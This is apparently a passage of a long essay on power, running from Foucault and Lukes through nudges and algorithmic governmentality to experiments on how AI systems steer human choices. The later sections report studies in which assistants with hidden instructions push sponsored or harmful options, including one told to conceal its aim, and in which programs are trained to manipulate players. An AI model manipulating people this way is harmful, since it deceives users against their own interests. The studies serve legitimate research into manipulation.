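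People can have such a capacity to different degrees. Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, says that agents have power with respect to an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it comes about. If the law requires a sentence of exactly two years for a certain crime, the judge has less power over the length than if she could choose anything from a fine to ten years. Her power differs even though the same guards are ready to enforce the sentence in both cases. Under the strict law, she could truthfully tell the convicted man that she had no choice about the two years, which leaves open who chose that length.

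### Who is answerable

In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the tractor driver who has come to knock down his house. The driver says he has orders from the bank, and the bank has orders from the East. The farmer asks whom he can shoot, and the driver answers that there may be nobody.

Sociologists have raised a similar difficulty for Foucault. He described the disciplining of whole societies since the eighteenth century, but if power has no centre, it is hard to say who has been doing the disciplining. In his 1982 essay he held that only persons exercise power, which suggests an answer. Teachers rank pupils, foremen time workers, and doctors advise parents, each for their own reasons, so many people do the disciplining without anyone being in charge of all of it. This doesn't settle who is answerable for the overall result.

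In *Nobody to shoot?*, Hayward and Lukes (2008) debate whether power can be held as a capacity, using housing in older American cities as their main example. Both think that poor and Black residents face serious limits on where they can live, and that these limits could be removed. They disagree about when to call such limits power.

Lukes ties power to responsibility. In his view, a landlord who turns away Black tenants has power over them, and so does an official who could do something about the shortage of decent housing but doesn't. He attributes power to particular people or groups if they could have made a difference by acting otherwise, whether or not they intended the outcome or took any action. When a shortage results from thousands of separate decisions that nobody could have controlled, he attributes it to structure rather than power.

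Hayward thinks this leaves out too much. In the twentieth century, factories and white middle-class families moved out of many cities. Nobody coordinated these moves, and few people would blame a family for choosing a suburb. But together the moves eroded the cities' tax base just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving from the South and needed homes. The suburbs controlled their own zoning and spent their taxes on their own residents, so people who moved there could escape the city's problems. Lawmakers could change these arrangements, and Hayward wants researchers of power to study them even where no individual has done wrong.

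The history of federal mortgages helps Hayward's case because it shows how power exercised by identifiable people can turn into a structure. Up to the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages on close to a third of new American housing, and less than 2% of the mortgages it insured went to African Americans. A critic could then name the officials who wrote and applied the rules. By 2008, she says, no government agency discriminated in this way. But white families had built up property and an interest in protecting its value, and the old pattern continued through the ordinary choices of people who had never met those officials.

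The disagreement has practical consequences. According to Hayward, the US Supreme Court under Chief Justice Earl Warren granted remedies for discrimination when plaintiffs showed a pattern of discriminatory effects. Under his two successors, the Court required plaintiffs to prove that a public body had intended to discriminate. The stricter rule may leave people without a remedy if they cannot find a culprit, however clear the pattern is.

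Lukes replies that we can criticize a zoning law without calling it powerful. He also worries that talk of structures gives powerful people an excuse. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that the Constitution made state and local officials the first responders. A sheriff in Michigan sent food, water and a rescue team despite his governor's plea to wait for a formal request. Lukes uses the contrast to suggest that the limits on officials were partly in their own minds. The comparison is somewhat persuasive, but a sheriff who sends supplies takes a much smaller legal risk than a government that sends combat troops into a state without its governor's consent.

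Hayward accepts that people may avoid responsibility by blaming "the system", but she points out that they can also avoid it by saying that no one is to blame. A defender of the suburbs could say that since nobody intended the inequality, nobody has to do anything about it. She adopts the philosopher Iris Young's idea of a shared political responsibility, which falls on people who contribute to an outcome even if they are not to blame for it. It obliges them to try to understand the process and to work together to change it.

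Lukes moves closer to Hayward's view when he grants that people may be responsible, and therefore powerful, because they could help to remedy a problem they did not cause. Their remaining disagreement is partly about words. *Agency and structure (2008)* argues that the two ways of speaking can describe the same world without contradiction, and that the choice between them reflects the questions people are asking and how they want to assign responsibility. But Bates (2010), in *Re-structuring Power*, argues that neither Lukes nor Hayward fully shows how power exists in both structures and agents.

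Lukes's concession gives another reason to reject the claim that power exists only when someone exercises it. Suppose a suburban council inherits a rule against building flats. The councillors who passed it are dead, and the present ones have never discussed it. If power exists only in its exercise, the present council has no power over the rule until it acts, and it is hard to see why anyone should complain to it. But the council could repeal the rule next month. The sociologist C. Wright Mills, whom Lukes quotes, wrote that the failure of people in such positions to decide "is itself an act that is often of greater consequence". Failing to decide may not strictly be an act, but the councillors are answerable for leaving the rule alone because they can change it.

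Many people may share such an ability. Abizadeh imagines three assassins pushing a car with a victim inside over a cliff, when any two could have done it. None was needed, and none could have done it alone, but each helped cause the death. Similarly, a councillor whose side wins a vote by a wide margin cannot excuse herself by saying that the others would have won without her. A family that moved to the suburbs can offer this excuse more plausibly, since it took no part in a common plan and had a far smaller effect.

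Foucault's claim that patterns of power have aims but no single author therefore holds, provided that "no author" is not taken to mean "nobody answerable". The suburban pattern had no author, but landlords discriminated, officials wrote mortgage rules, and councils could now let people build flats.

Finding these people does not settle whether the arrangement is acceptable. Hayward (2006), in *On power and responsibility*, proposes judging a power relation by how far the people it affects can help shape and reshape it. The ban on flats does badly by that standard, even if every councillor means well, because the people who would have rented the flats cannot live in the suburb and so cannot vote there.

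## Governing people by arranging their surroundings

By banning flats, a suburban council changes which homes people can find there, so those who would have rented the flats end up living somewhere else without being ordered to. Foucault examined this way of governing most closely in his lectures of 1978 and 1979, a few years before he defined governing as structuring what others can do.

### The milieu

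In the first lecture of *Security, Territory, Population*, on 11 January 1978, Foucault compared how European authorities had dealt with three diseases. Medieval towns excluded lepers through laws and religious rituals, which divided everyone into those who had leprosy and those who did not. During plagues, officials divided a town into a grid and told the inhabitants when they could go out, what to eat and when to open their doors to inspectors. Authorities fighting smallpox in the eighteenth century asked statistical questions, such as how many people caught it, at what age, how many died and how risky inoculation was. Foucault called these approaches law, discipline and security. By "security" he meant managing risks across a whole population. He did not think each approach replaced the one before, since a smallpox campaign can still use laws and inspections.

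Foucault's main example of security was the port of Nantes. In 1755 the architect Vigné de Vigny proposed cutting wide streets through the crowded town. The streets would let out the foul vapours, called miasmas, that people blamed for disease. They would also ease trade within the town, connect it to outside roads without losing control of customs, and help the authorities watch who came and went. Growing towns were taking down their walls, so they could no longer keep out thieves and vagrants by shutting the gates at night.

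The founders of a new town such as Richelieu started with empty ground and decided where each rank and trade would go, with taller houses on the main street and smaller ones on the side streets. Foucault considered this a disciplinary plan. Vigny worked with the river, islands and buildings that Nantes already had. He expected some theft and disease to continue and tried to reduce them. He also had to allow for the arrival of boats, carts and people in numbers he could not predict.

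Foucault called such surroundings a *milieu*, a word the town planners did not use themselves. Physicists had used it to explain how one body can act on another at a distance. A milieu includes natural things such as marshes and hills, and artificial ones such as houses and crowds. An effect in a milieu can also become a cause. People thought that overcrowding produced miasmas, that these caused disease and death, and that the corpses then produced more miasmas. A planner who widened the streets hoped to interrupt this cycle without telling anyone how to live.

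Foucault found the same idea in a book on population that Jean-Baptiste Moheau published in 1778. Moheau wrote that sovereigns govern their subjects' physical and moral existence by wise laws, but also "through the inconvenience of taxes" and the freedom that comes from lifting them. He hoped that governments might one day use such means to shape the national character however they wished.

Foucault's 1982 definition of power covers only some effects of widening streets. A carter's new route to the quay counts, because he has to decide whether to use it. Cleaner air, if wider streets really produced it, would fall outside the definition because it would have helped a man asleep in bed as much as anyone else. In 1978 Foucault included both effects, because he was describing attempts to influence a population as living beings bound to their physical surroundings.

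### Changing the game instead of the players

On 21 March 1979, in the course published as *The Birth of Biopolitics*, Foucault discussed the American economist Gary Becker's analysis of crime. As Foucault presented it, a crime is any action that puts a person at risk of a penalty, and a criminal is anyone who expects to profit from an action and accepts that risk. Foucault pointed out that the French penal code defined crime in much the same way. Another economist, Isaac Ehrlich, added that people who love or hate others respond to gains and losses as readily as people who are indifferent.

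A government that accepts this can try to change what people stand to gain or lose without changing their character. Foucault imagined a big shop that loses 20% of its turnover to theft. It can halve the losses quite cheaply, but getting them below 5% is very difficult. At some point the guards cost more than they save, so the owner has to decide how much theft to tolerate.

Foucault's other example was illegal drugs. Until the 1970s, law enforcement had mostly tried to cut the supply. Prices rose, the biggest dealers grew stronger, and addicts who would pay any price robbed people to get the money. In 1973 Eatherly and Moore proposed making drugs expensive for new users, who might then stop, and cheap for addicts, who would buy them anyway. Dealers were doing the reverse, offering beginners a low price and raising it once they were addicted. The proposal would have changed what each group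 did without persuading anybody that drugs were wrong.

Foucault said that in such a programme, government acts "on the rules of the game rather than on the players", which he called an "environmental type of intervention". His lecture notes describe a framework around the individual that is loose enough to let him play.

Training differs because it is meant to give people habits that they keep in other places. If the handwriting teacher succeeds, the child also writes neatly at home. A shopkeeper who moves the expensive whisky behind the counter makes it harder to steal, but he need not know anything about his customers and does not give them a new habit. A thief who gives up there may be just as willing to steal from the shop next door.

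In practice the two often go together, and a change in the rules may eventually change the players. Someone who walks to work for ten years because parking is expensive may come to enjoy walking. Foucault ended his notes by asking whether this kind of government deals with "natural subjects", and he left the question open. He was describing what he called the image or theme of a society on the horizon of this economic thinking, and he did not say that any society had given up discipline.

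Scholars disagree about whether he approved. Behrent (2009) argues in *Liberalism without Humanism* that Foucault strategically endorsed neoliberalism in these years. Newheiser argues in *Foucault, Gary Becker and the Critique of Neoliberalism* that he was criticizing its claim to preserve individual liberty. In the lecture, Foucault describes the programme with evident interest but does not judge it. Whatever he felt in 1979, his 1982 definition supports Newheiser's point about liberty, because a government that changes prices to change what people do exercises power over them even if it forbids nothing.

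### Nudges

In 2008 the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the name "nudge" to a milder way of arranging people's surroundings. They defined it as any aspect of "choice architecture" that predictably alters people's behaviour without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives. *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* (Mills, 2022) quotes a further condition, that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) repeats Thaler and Sunstein's example of a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake.

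Steering means changing what people tend to choose while leaving their options open. A nudge is a form of steering, and is much narrower than Foucault's environmental intervention. The drug proposal relied on prices, so it was not a nudge, and neither was the supermarket contract that made refusing overtime expensive.

Suppose a union has won back the shelf-stacker's thirty guaranteed hours, so she loses only the overtime pay if she refuses a Saturday shift. The manager now has staff book shifts through an app. He can still get more people to work on Saturdays by changing the default, the order in which the app lists shifts, or how hard it is to say no.

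#### A default

The manager changes the app so that the box marked "available on Saturdays" starts off ticked instead of empty. The shelf-stacker can still choose whether to be available, and the pay is the same. But doing nothing now puts her on the rota, and to keep her Saturday free she has to find the box and untick it. As Mills notes, people tend to stay with the default option.

Defaults are an awkward case for Foucault, because he held that power works on people who act, and a default can take effect when someone does nothing. Suppose a pre-ticked box puts a worker on the rota, even if she is asleep, unless she has unticked it. This still differs from physical force. A sleeping man carried out of a room ends up outside whatever he decides, whereas she can untick the box, and her manager still needs her to turn up. If nobody has told her about the box, however, she has no chance to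 refuse until the rota appears.

#### An ordering

A scheduling app lists forty open shifts, ten to a screen, and the manager puts the Saturdays first. A Tuesday shift on the fourth screen pays the same and is just as available, but it takes longer to find. A worker who accepts the first tolerable shift will never reach it. The manager hasn't removed any shifts, but the order affects which ones the worker considers.

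Search engines do this on a much larger scale. Yeung describes how Google placed paid links at the top, followed by results ranked by its own measure of relevance. People were free in theory to look through hundreds of thousands of pages, but they were likely to visit only those listed on the first page or two of results.

#### An added inconvenience

The manager could also let staff accept a Saturday shift with one tap but require them to phone the office to decline it. An employee who declines then has to make the call as well as give up the overtime pay. This may still be a nudge if the call takes a minute, but not if she has to wait on hold for an hour, because declining is then no longer easy.

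The boundary is hard to draw. Yeung treats a speed hump as a nudge, because drivers can still go over it fast if they accept the jolt and perhaps some damage. Mills doubts that this burden is small enough for a nudge and suggests that a sign asking drivers to slow down might be a better example. Foucault's definition doesn't require settling this disagreement, since any added burden changes a person's field of possible action. But the size of the burden matters a great deal to anyone who claims that the options were still open.

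### Hypernudges

A speed hump also slows ambulances. Yeung coined "hypernudge" for techniques that avoid this bluntness by using large amounts of data to give each person a different choice environment and keep changing it. She compares the hump with Google Maps navigation.

Suppose a woman asks the app for directions to a hospital across town. The app compares routes using her phone's location and live traffic data, and suggests the ring road. She dislikes the ring road and turns off early. The app doesn't stop or punish her. It works out another route from her new position. Her slow progress past some roadworks becomes part of the traffic data, so the app may send the next driver a different way.

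Yeung identifies three ways information circulates in such a loop. The person's behaviour changes what she sees next. Data also goes back to the company, which can store it and use it for something else. Finally, trends across all users change what each of them sees, so the woman's route depends partly on what other users do.

The designer can also change the environment for everyone at once. A speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, while a single change by Facebook can affect millions of people. Yeung cites a 2015 account of Facebook's News Feed, which reported that the average user had access to about 1,500 posts a day but looked at only 300. The company typically changed how it ranked posts two or three times a week, and users who clicked on more photos saw more photos.

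The two examples differ in who sets the aim. The driver chose the hospital, and the app helps her get there. A Facebook user may only want to see what her friends are doing, but the company gains if she stays longer and sees more advertisements. Foucault's advice to establish the objectives of those who act is useful because the same kind of loop can serve the user or somebody else.

When the driver ignores an instruction, nobody has to respond, because the app just works from a new starting point. In the school that banned phones, by contrast, each new trick by the pupils forced the head teacher to think of another rule.

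#### What makes a hypernudge different

Mills thinks Yeung and later writers never clearly explained how a hypernudge relates to an ordinary nudge. Personalization cannot be the difference, because simple nudges can be personalized too. One American programme automatically texted high-school students about their financial aid applications. Students who had not begun received a reminder to begin, those who were halfway received one to finish, and those who had finished received one about supporting documents. The programme needed only a short computer script and a messaging system that school districts already had.

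Mills concludes that the text messages were not a hypernudge. They went out at fixed intervals and depended only on each student's progress, while Google Maps responds within moments to the driver, the traffic and other users. For Mills, a hypernudge is a "system" of nudges that keeps changing with feedback. Taken literally, this definition also covers the text messages, since they changed as students made progress. The difference seems to be one of degree, in how fast the system responds and how many kinds of data it uses.

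The word "system" is an improvement, though, because on Mills's definition no single instruction is a hypernudge, so a researcher can't judge the whole arrangement by testing one suggestion. Ignoring every recommendation on a phone all day takes a lot of effort, even if ignoring one takes none. Mills lists avoiding the nudges as one of three burdens that hypernudges may create, along with understanding them and being a subject of the designers' experiments. A hypernudge could therefore fail Thaler and Sunstein's condition even if each nudge in it were "easy and cheap to avoid."

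### Algorithmic governmentality

Yeung's driver hears each suggestion and decides how to respond, but Rouvroy and Berns (2013) argue in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* that much government by data does not need people to consider anything. They call this way of governing "algorithmic governmentality". It automatically collects and analyses huge amounts of data to "model, anticipate and pre-emptively affect possible behaviours".

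Rouvroy and Berns divide algorithmic governmentality into three stages, which merge in practice. Companies and governments first collect traces people leave, such as a purchase, a journey or the use of a word, often before anyone knows what the data will be for. Software then looks for correlations without anyone having to propose a hypothesis. Finally, the system matches individuals to profiles built from these correlations and acts on what they are likely to do. Rouvroy and Berns expect this last stage to work increasingly through people's surroundings, making disobedience less likely instead of constraining anyone directly. They consider this quite close to Foucault's account of security and the milieu.

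Their boldest claim is that algorithmic governmentality "circumvents and avoids reflexive human subjects". They argue that one click or pause means nothing by itself, even to the person who made it. The profile built from millions of them describes a pattern across many people. The individual usually can't see that pattern, and no one asks her to say who she is or who she might become.

Unlike the Christian pastor whom Foucault studied, someone who builds a profile doesn't need people to talk about themselves. People who refuse to behave as predicted don't throw the system into crisis either, because the wrong prediction becomes data for improving the model. Rouvroy and Berns conclude that the moments of reflection, criticism and defiance in which people form themselves as subjects keep getting harder to reach, or are postponed.

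Rouvroy and Berns illustrate this with a traveller who looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa leaving in three days. The airline's website shows a fare of €180. When she returns half an hour later, having found nothing cheaper elsewhere, the fare is €230 because the site has classed her as a "captive" traveller who really needs the ticket. Alarmed by the rise, she buys at once, although another computer would still have shown €180. They describe her purchase as something like a reflex, which the site triggers before she has time to form a desire of her own.

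The example doesn't quite fit that description. The traveller wanted to go to Pisa before the site did anything, and she had already compared prices. The higher fare gave her a reason to hurry, though a misleading one. On Forst's account, power works by changing the reasons people recognize, so even a lie works through a person's thinking. The airline may have deceived her without bypassing her judgment. The airline also changed the price, so Thaler and Sunstein would not call this a nudge.

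Rouvroy and Berns argue that power now addresses people mainly through profiles, as a possible fraudster or a promising student, regardless of what those people can understand or want. But they deny that people are nothing but networks of data, that such systems have total control over them, or that people are simply ceasing to be subjects.

Foucault's lecture on crime contains a precedent for this form of the claim. He said that economists such as Becker considered the individual only as *homo œconomicus*, economic man, and that this figure was the "interface of government and the individual". He added that this did not mean every individual was an economic man. Governments were therefore ignoring most of a person long before big data. But Becker assumed that a criminal weighs profit against risk, and someone who builds a profile of a person need not assume any such reasoning.

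### People who can still refuse

*Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances* accepts much of this account but denies that algorithmic systems have absolute power over people. It cites Foucault's statement that power is exercised only over free subjects. People can still question, disagree and disobey, even if their room to do so is limited.

On this reading, the systems still govern people who choose. A recommendation affects what someone watches only if she plays the film, and she may turn it off after five minutes. Knowing people through records has long been part of governing them, and the profile would be a new way to do this. In 1611 Turquet de Mayerne wanted officials to register everyone's occupation, and few of those people would have had much say in what the register was for.

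This answer is sound but limited, because Foucault's condition is easy to meet. Someone who watches six episodes in a row because each starts automatically could have stopped after the first, yet may never have considered it. Schubert distinguishes being able to act otherwise from being able to question one's wants. Both sides could therefore be right, since the viewer may be free in Foucault's sense and still have had no occasion to reflect.

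Other writers doubt that there is a ready-made subject to bypass. Baumer, Taylor and colleagues (2024) hold that selves are continuously "brought into being" by arrangements of people, structures and processes. Similarly, *From Disciplinary Societies to Algorithmic Control* (2025) proposes an "algorithmically modulated subject" and cites Docherty's study of how Facebook encourages people to like, comment and share until these become habits.

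If this is right, the systems change the rules of the game and also train the players, as schools and workshops did, but without a teacher who watches each pupil. Some of this training requires reflection. A teenager who studies which of her photos get the most likes, and then changes how she dresses, is thinking hard about herself, though largely in terms of what the ranking rewards. Such cases count against the claim that algorithmic governmentality produces no subjects, but they don't show that the teenager could easily reject the standard she is using.

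### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The dispute is hard to settle partly because "bypassing the subject" can describe either how a system classifies people or how it changes what they do, and each claim needs its own evidence.

A researcher can check a system's records to find out whether it classifies people without involving them. The records should show what data the system used, whether anyone told the people concerned, and whether their own explanations could have changed the result. Milan (2024) reports that people subject to SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, did not know that it was classifying them, so their reflections could hardly have played a part. But SyRI helped officials decide whom to investigate, rather than steering claimants towards one of several options. It therefore provides good evidence about classification but little evidence about whether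 steering avoids people's judgment.

To study steering, a researcher would need to change something that matters only to a person who is thinking about the choice. Yeung imagines a notice at the cafeteria entrance explaining that the healthier food was put in front to get more customers to choose it. She quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that the mechanisms behind nudges "work best in the dark".

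Suppose 40 customers in 100 take fruit when the cake is in front, and 60 do when the fruit is in front. If the number fell to 45 after the notice went up, the nudge would have worked largely because people were unaware of it. The fall would also show that they could reconsider once they knew, so the result would partly support each side. If the number stayed at 60, customers may have read the notice and agreed with it, or they may have walked past it. To find out, the researcher would have to ask who had read it and offer those people a free swap at the till.

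Another test would be to give buyers more time. An airline could show all its returning visitors a higher fare but promise a random half of them that it would hold the fare until the next day. If far fewer of that half bought the ticket, the others probably bought it because they felt rushed. If about as many did, the theory that the site triggers a reflex would look weak, at least for flights.

Evidence that people respond to prices would establish only that they can act otherwise, which Rouvroy and Berns do not deny. Ehrlich argued that people respond to gains and losses whatever their state of mind, so a change in behaviour after a price rise could come from careful thought or from habit.

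Their claim that reflection keeps getting postponed concerns longer periods. Testing it would mean following similar people with and without personalized feeds, perhaps for a year, and checking whether they could explain their preferences, looked for alternatives or changed their settings. *Algorithmic Governmentality, Digital Sovereignty, and Agency Affordances* reports a short study relevant to part of this. In 2020, 47 people used their rights under European data protection law to request their data from a platform such as Facebook, Spotify or TikTok. They explored what the platform revealed about them and answered fifteen questions in a diary. The experience led them to reflect on their relationship with the platform and on what control they wanted.

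So people can think critically about a system's profile of them when they see it. But the participants were master's students on a course about data and privacy, and 77% had never made such a request before. The study is evidence against the idea that profiling destroys people's ability to reflect, but much weaker evidence against the idea that they rarely get the chance to, because these students had a legal right, a set of questions and a team of researchers to help them.

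## How far AI systems steer choices, and what option measures record

Researchers measure how far a system moves people's choices by randomly assigning people to different versions of it and comparing what they do. In several such experiments with AI, the results shifted even though no one lost any options. Some of the systems changed the order or timing of what people encountered without commenting on it, while others used conversation to steer people towards a particular option.

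### A game with two squares

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a program to steer people's choices in a simple game. Players repeatedly chose between a square on the left of the screen and one on the right, and a smiley or sad face showed whether each choice had earned a reward. The program was trained to get players to pick one square, the target, as often as possible. Before each choice, it decided which squares would earn a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it could not simply reward the target more often.

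The researchers trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had played an ordinary version of the game. They then trained the program against this imitation, because training it on real people would have taken far too long. When 157 new people played against the program online, they picked the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards.

The program achieved this by timing the rewards. It tended to place them on the target square when the player was about to pick it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to pick that one. Players could still press either square on every turn, but they saw only the result of their choice, so they could not know about the rewards they had missed.

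The method also worked in two other games. In one, players pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one. They averaged 11.7 errors when the program chose when the rare shapes appeared, and 9.5 when the rare shapes appeared at random. In the other, players invested money with the program, which could return any share of it. A version trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. A version trained to even out earnings narrowed the gap between the two sides, so the method can also make outcomes fairer.

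These games had low stakes, and the program controlled everything that followed from a choice. A company that ranks posts or products usually controls much less.

### Reordering a feed

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that changed what 1,256 American users of X saw in their feeds in the summer of 2024. A browser extension intercepted each person's feed, and a language model identified posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The researchers moved these posts far down the feed for some users and added more of them for others. Control groups kept their normal feeds. The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers altered the feeds only in the last seven.

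Users who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, people with fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, but the final survey showed no lasting effect on emotions. There was no significant change in how long people spent on X or how often they reposted or liked posts. About 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, and others guessed wrongly about what had changed.

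Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University, "We didn't remove anything." Users could still reach the demoted posts by scrolling far enough. But the researchers made feeds more hostile by adding posts from other participants' feeds, so only the results for the group that saw fewer hostile posts show the effect of reordering alone. The experiment provides better evidence about feelings than about choices, since the researchers found no measurable change in what people did on the platform.

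Two degrees is a small shift, although Piccardi and colleagues equate it with about three years of growing dislike between American parties. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a larger and longer experiment. It tested five alternative ways of choosing posts on Facebook, Reddit and X, and followed 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US election. On average, the changes narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees.

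Only three of the ten outcomes that Stray and colleagues had planned to measure changed significantly. Hostility between the parties fell, people reported slightly fewer positive experiences, and their time on the platforms changed by less than half a minute a day, rising on X and falling on the other two. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. Three of their five algorithms replaced or added posts, and the other two only reordered them. Of those two, the one that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones significantly reduced hostility, but the one that only raised constructive posts did not.

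These researchers wrote their own rankings, but in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the algorithm X was using in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 American users to stay for about seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one showing posts from accounts they followed. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became somewhat more conservative in their views on policy and current events. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other party did not change.

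Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The algorithm led new users to follow conservative activists, and people who already followed such accounts kept seeing their posts in the chronological feed. The researchers acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the others in ways they could not measure.

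The algorithm added posts as well as reordering them, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ranking either. Still, it shows why it can be misleading to say that users can always switch back. At the time, anyone outside the experiment could return to the chronological feed with a click, but that would not have restored the list of accounts they used to follow.

### Placing a product and arguing for it

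The clearest comparison between arranging options and arguing for one is a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of eBooks to choose a book from a real catalogue. They had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to an assistant running on one of five leading language models. Each person made one choice in one session.

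| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat that also argued for the sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat that argued but had instructions to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

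The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

If people had chosen at random, 20% would have taken a sponsored book. The share on the search page did not differ significantly from that, and putting sponsored books first in the chat added only a few points. When the assistant also argued for them, the share rose by another 34 points, so its arguments led roughly one more person in three to take a sponsored book. Labels did not significantly reduce the effect. Telling the assistant to hide its aim made the effect smaller but also harder for people to notice.

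The assistants praised sponsored books and talked down the others by adding caveats or describing them flatly. Conversations in which they talked down the alternatives more were more likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book. The researchers did not vary these tactics at random, so the link may partly reflect differences between readers. In rare cases, the assistants made things up.

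Salvi and colleagues think the assistants convinced people rather than just getting them to comply, because participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the assistant had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. But few participants seem to have cared much about their choice, which weakens this evidence. Only 30% to 39% kept the book in any group, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups where the assistant had argued, or roughly one in seven of the people who had kept one.

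Wording can affect what people choose even when the facts stay the same. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports two experiments, with 529 participants, in which a language model wrote the explanations beside recommended products. Each explanation included the same verified fact about sustainability. When it stated the fact plainly, people chose the sustainable product no more often than chance. Describing its good consequences, or saying that other people choose such products, roughly doubled the odds. Doubling even odds would raise the probability from 50% to about 67%. The products and the recommender system were the same throughout, and people were as satisfied with their choices as before.

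### Assistants with hidden aims

The readers in the shopping experiment risked little more than choosing a book they wouldn't enjoy. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied choices that could hurt the person making them, using imaginary scenarios about spending money or handling emotional problems. Each scenario had one option the researchers considered best and three they considered harmful. The 233 participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI assistant, and then rated them again.

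One assistant tried to help. Another had secret instructions to push a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of established psychological tactics. In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases after talking to the helpful assistant and in about 42% after talking to either manipulative one. In the financial scenarios, they did so in about 60% of cases after talking to the manipulative assistants. The paper gives two figures for the helpful assistant there, 28.3% and 35.8%, both well below 60%.

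The list of tactics did not significantly change how often people moved to a harmful option. A hidden instruction was enough, so a company would not need a persuasion expert to get such results.

Sabour and colleagues did not directly ask people whether the assistant had other motives. In the financial scenarios, 13% of those who used the simpler manipulative assistant mentioned signs of such motives unprompted, as did 29% of those whose assistant had the tactics. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 8% and 10%. These figures probably underestimate how many people were suspicious, because some may have noticed and said nothing. Most participants still rated the manipulative assistants as helpful.

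Nobody lost money in this study, and people may be more careful with their own savings. But participants rated the options beforehand, so the researchers could see whether the assistant had moved someone away from an option they already preferred, which a count of final choices would not have shown.

### Suggestions that finish a sentence

A sentence suggested by a writing assistant takes less effort to accept than to write, and it also contains a claim. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side. Waldron (2023) reported in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that these people were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely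 to say afterwards that they agreed with the side it favoured.

The writers could have ignored every suggestion, and *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of why many people don't. A suggestion draws the writer's attention as she is deciding what to say, and it affects which ideas feel natural next. She may then rewrite it in her own tone and add her own experiences, which mixes the assistant's framing into her own reasoning. The study could not establish that this changes opinions, and its main findings apply to assistants that take a side. If the explanation is right, asking people whether they agree with what they wrote is a poor test of whether an assistant steered them.

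### Empowerment

These experiments measure steering by comparing groups. AI researchers have also tried to measure power from the structure of a situation, by asking what someone could bring about in it. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, want such a measure because an AI system might gather power, and because people might lose it through many small changes, none of which seems alarming on its own.

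The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the best-known measure, called empowerment, in 2005. They described it, in a phrase that *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) quotes, as "how much control or influence" an agent has. Formally, it is the most information that an agent's actions can carry to what it later observes:

E = max I(A; S)

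Here *A* is the agent's action, or a series of actions, and *S* is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. The mutual information, I(A; S), measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *S*. The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions. The unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

In simple cases this amounts to counting the states an agent can reliably bring about. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) assigns 0 bits to an agent whose actions do nothing, and log₂ N bits to one that can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states. A working light switch gives its user 1 bit, while a dead switch gives 0 bits however often the user presses it.

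Actions with unpredictable results count only partially, so empowerment need not be a whole number. Klyubin's version counts only effects that the agent can observe. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, describes it as combining influence on the world with the ability to perceive that influence. If someone posts a letter and never learns whether it arrived, its arrival adds nothing to their empowerment.

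#### Four options

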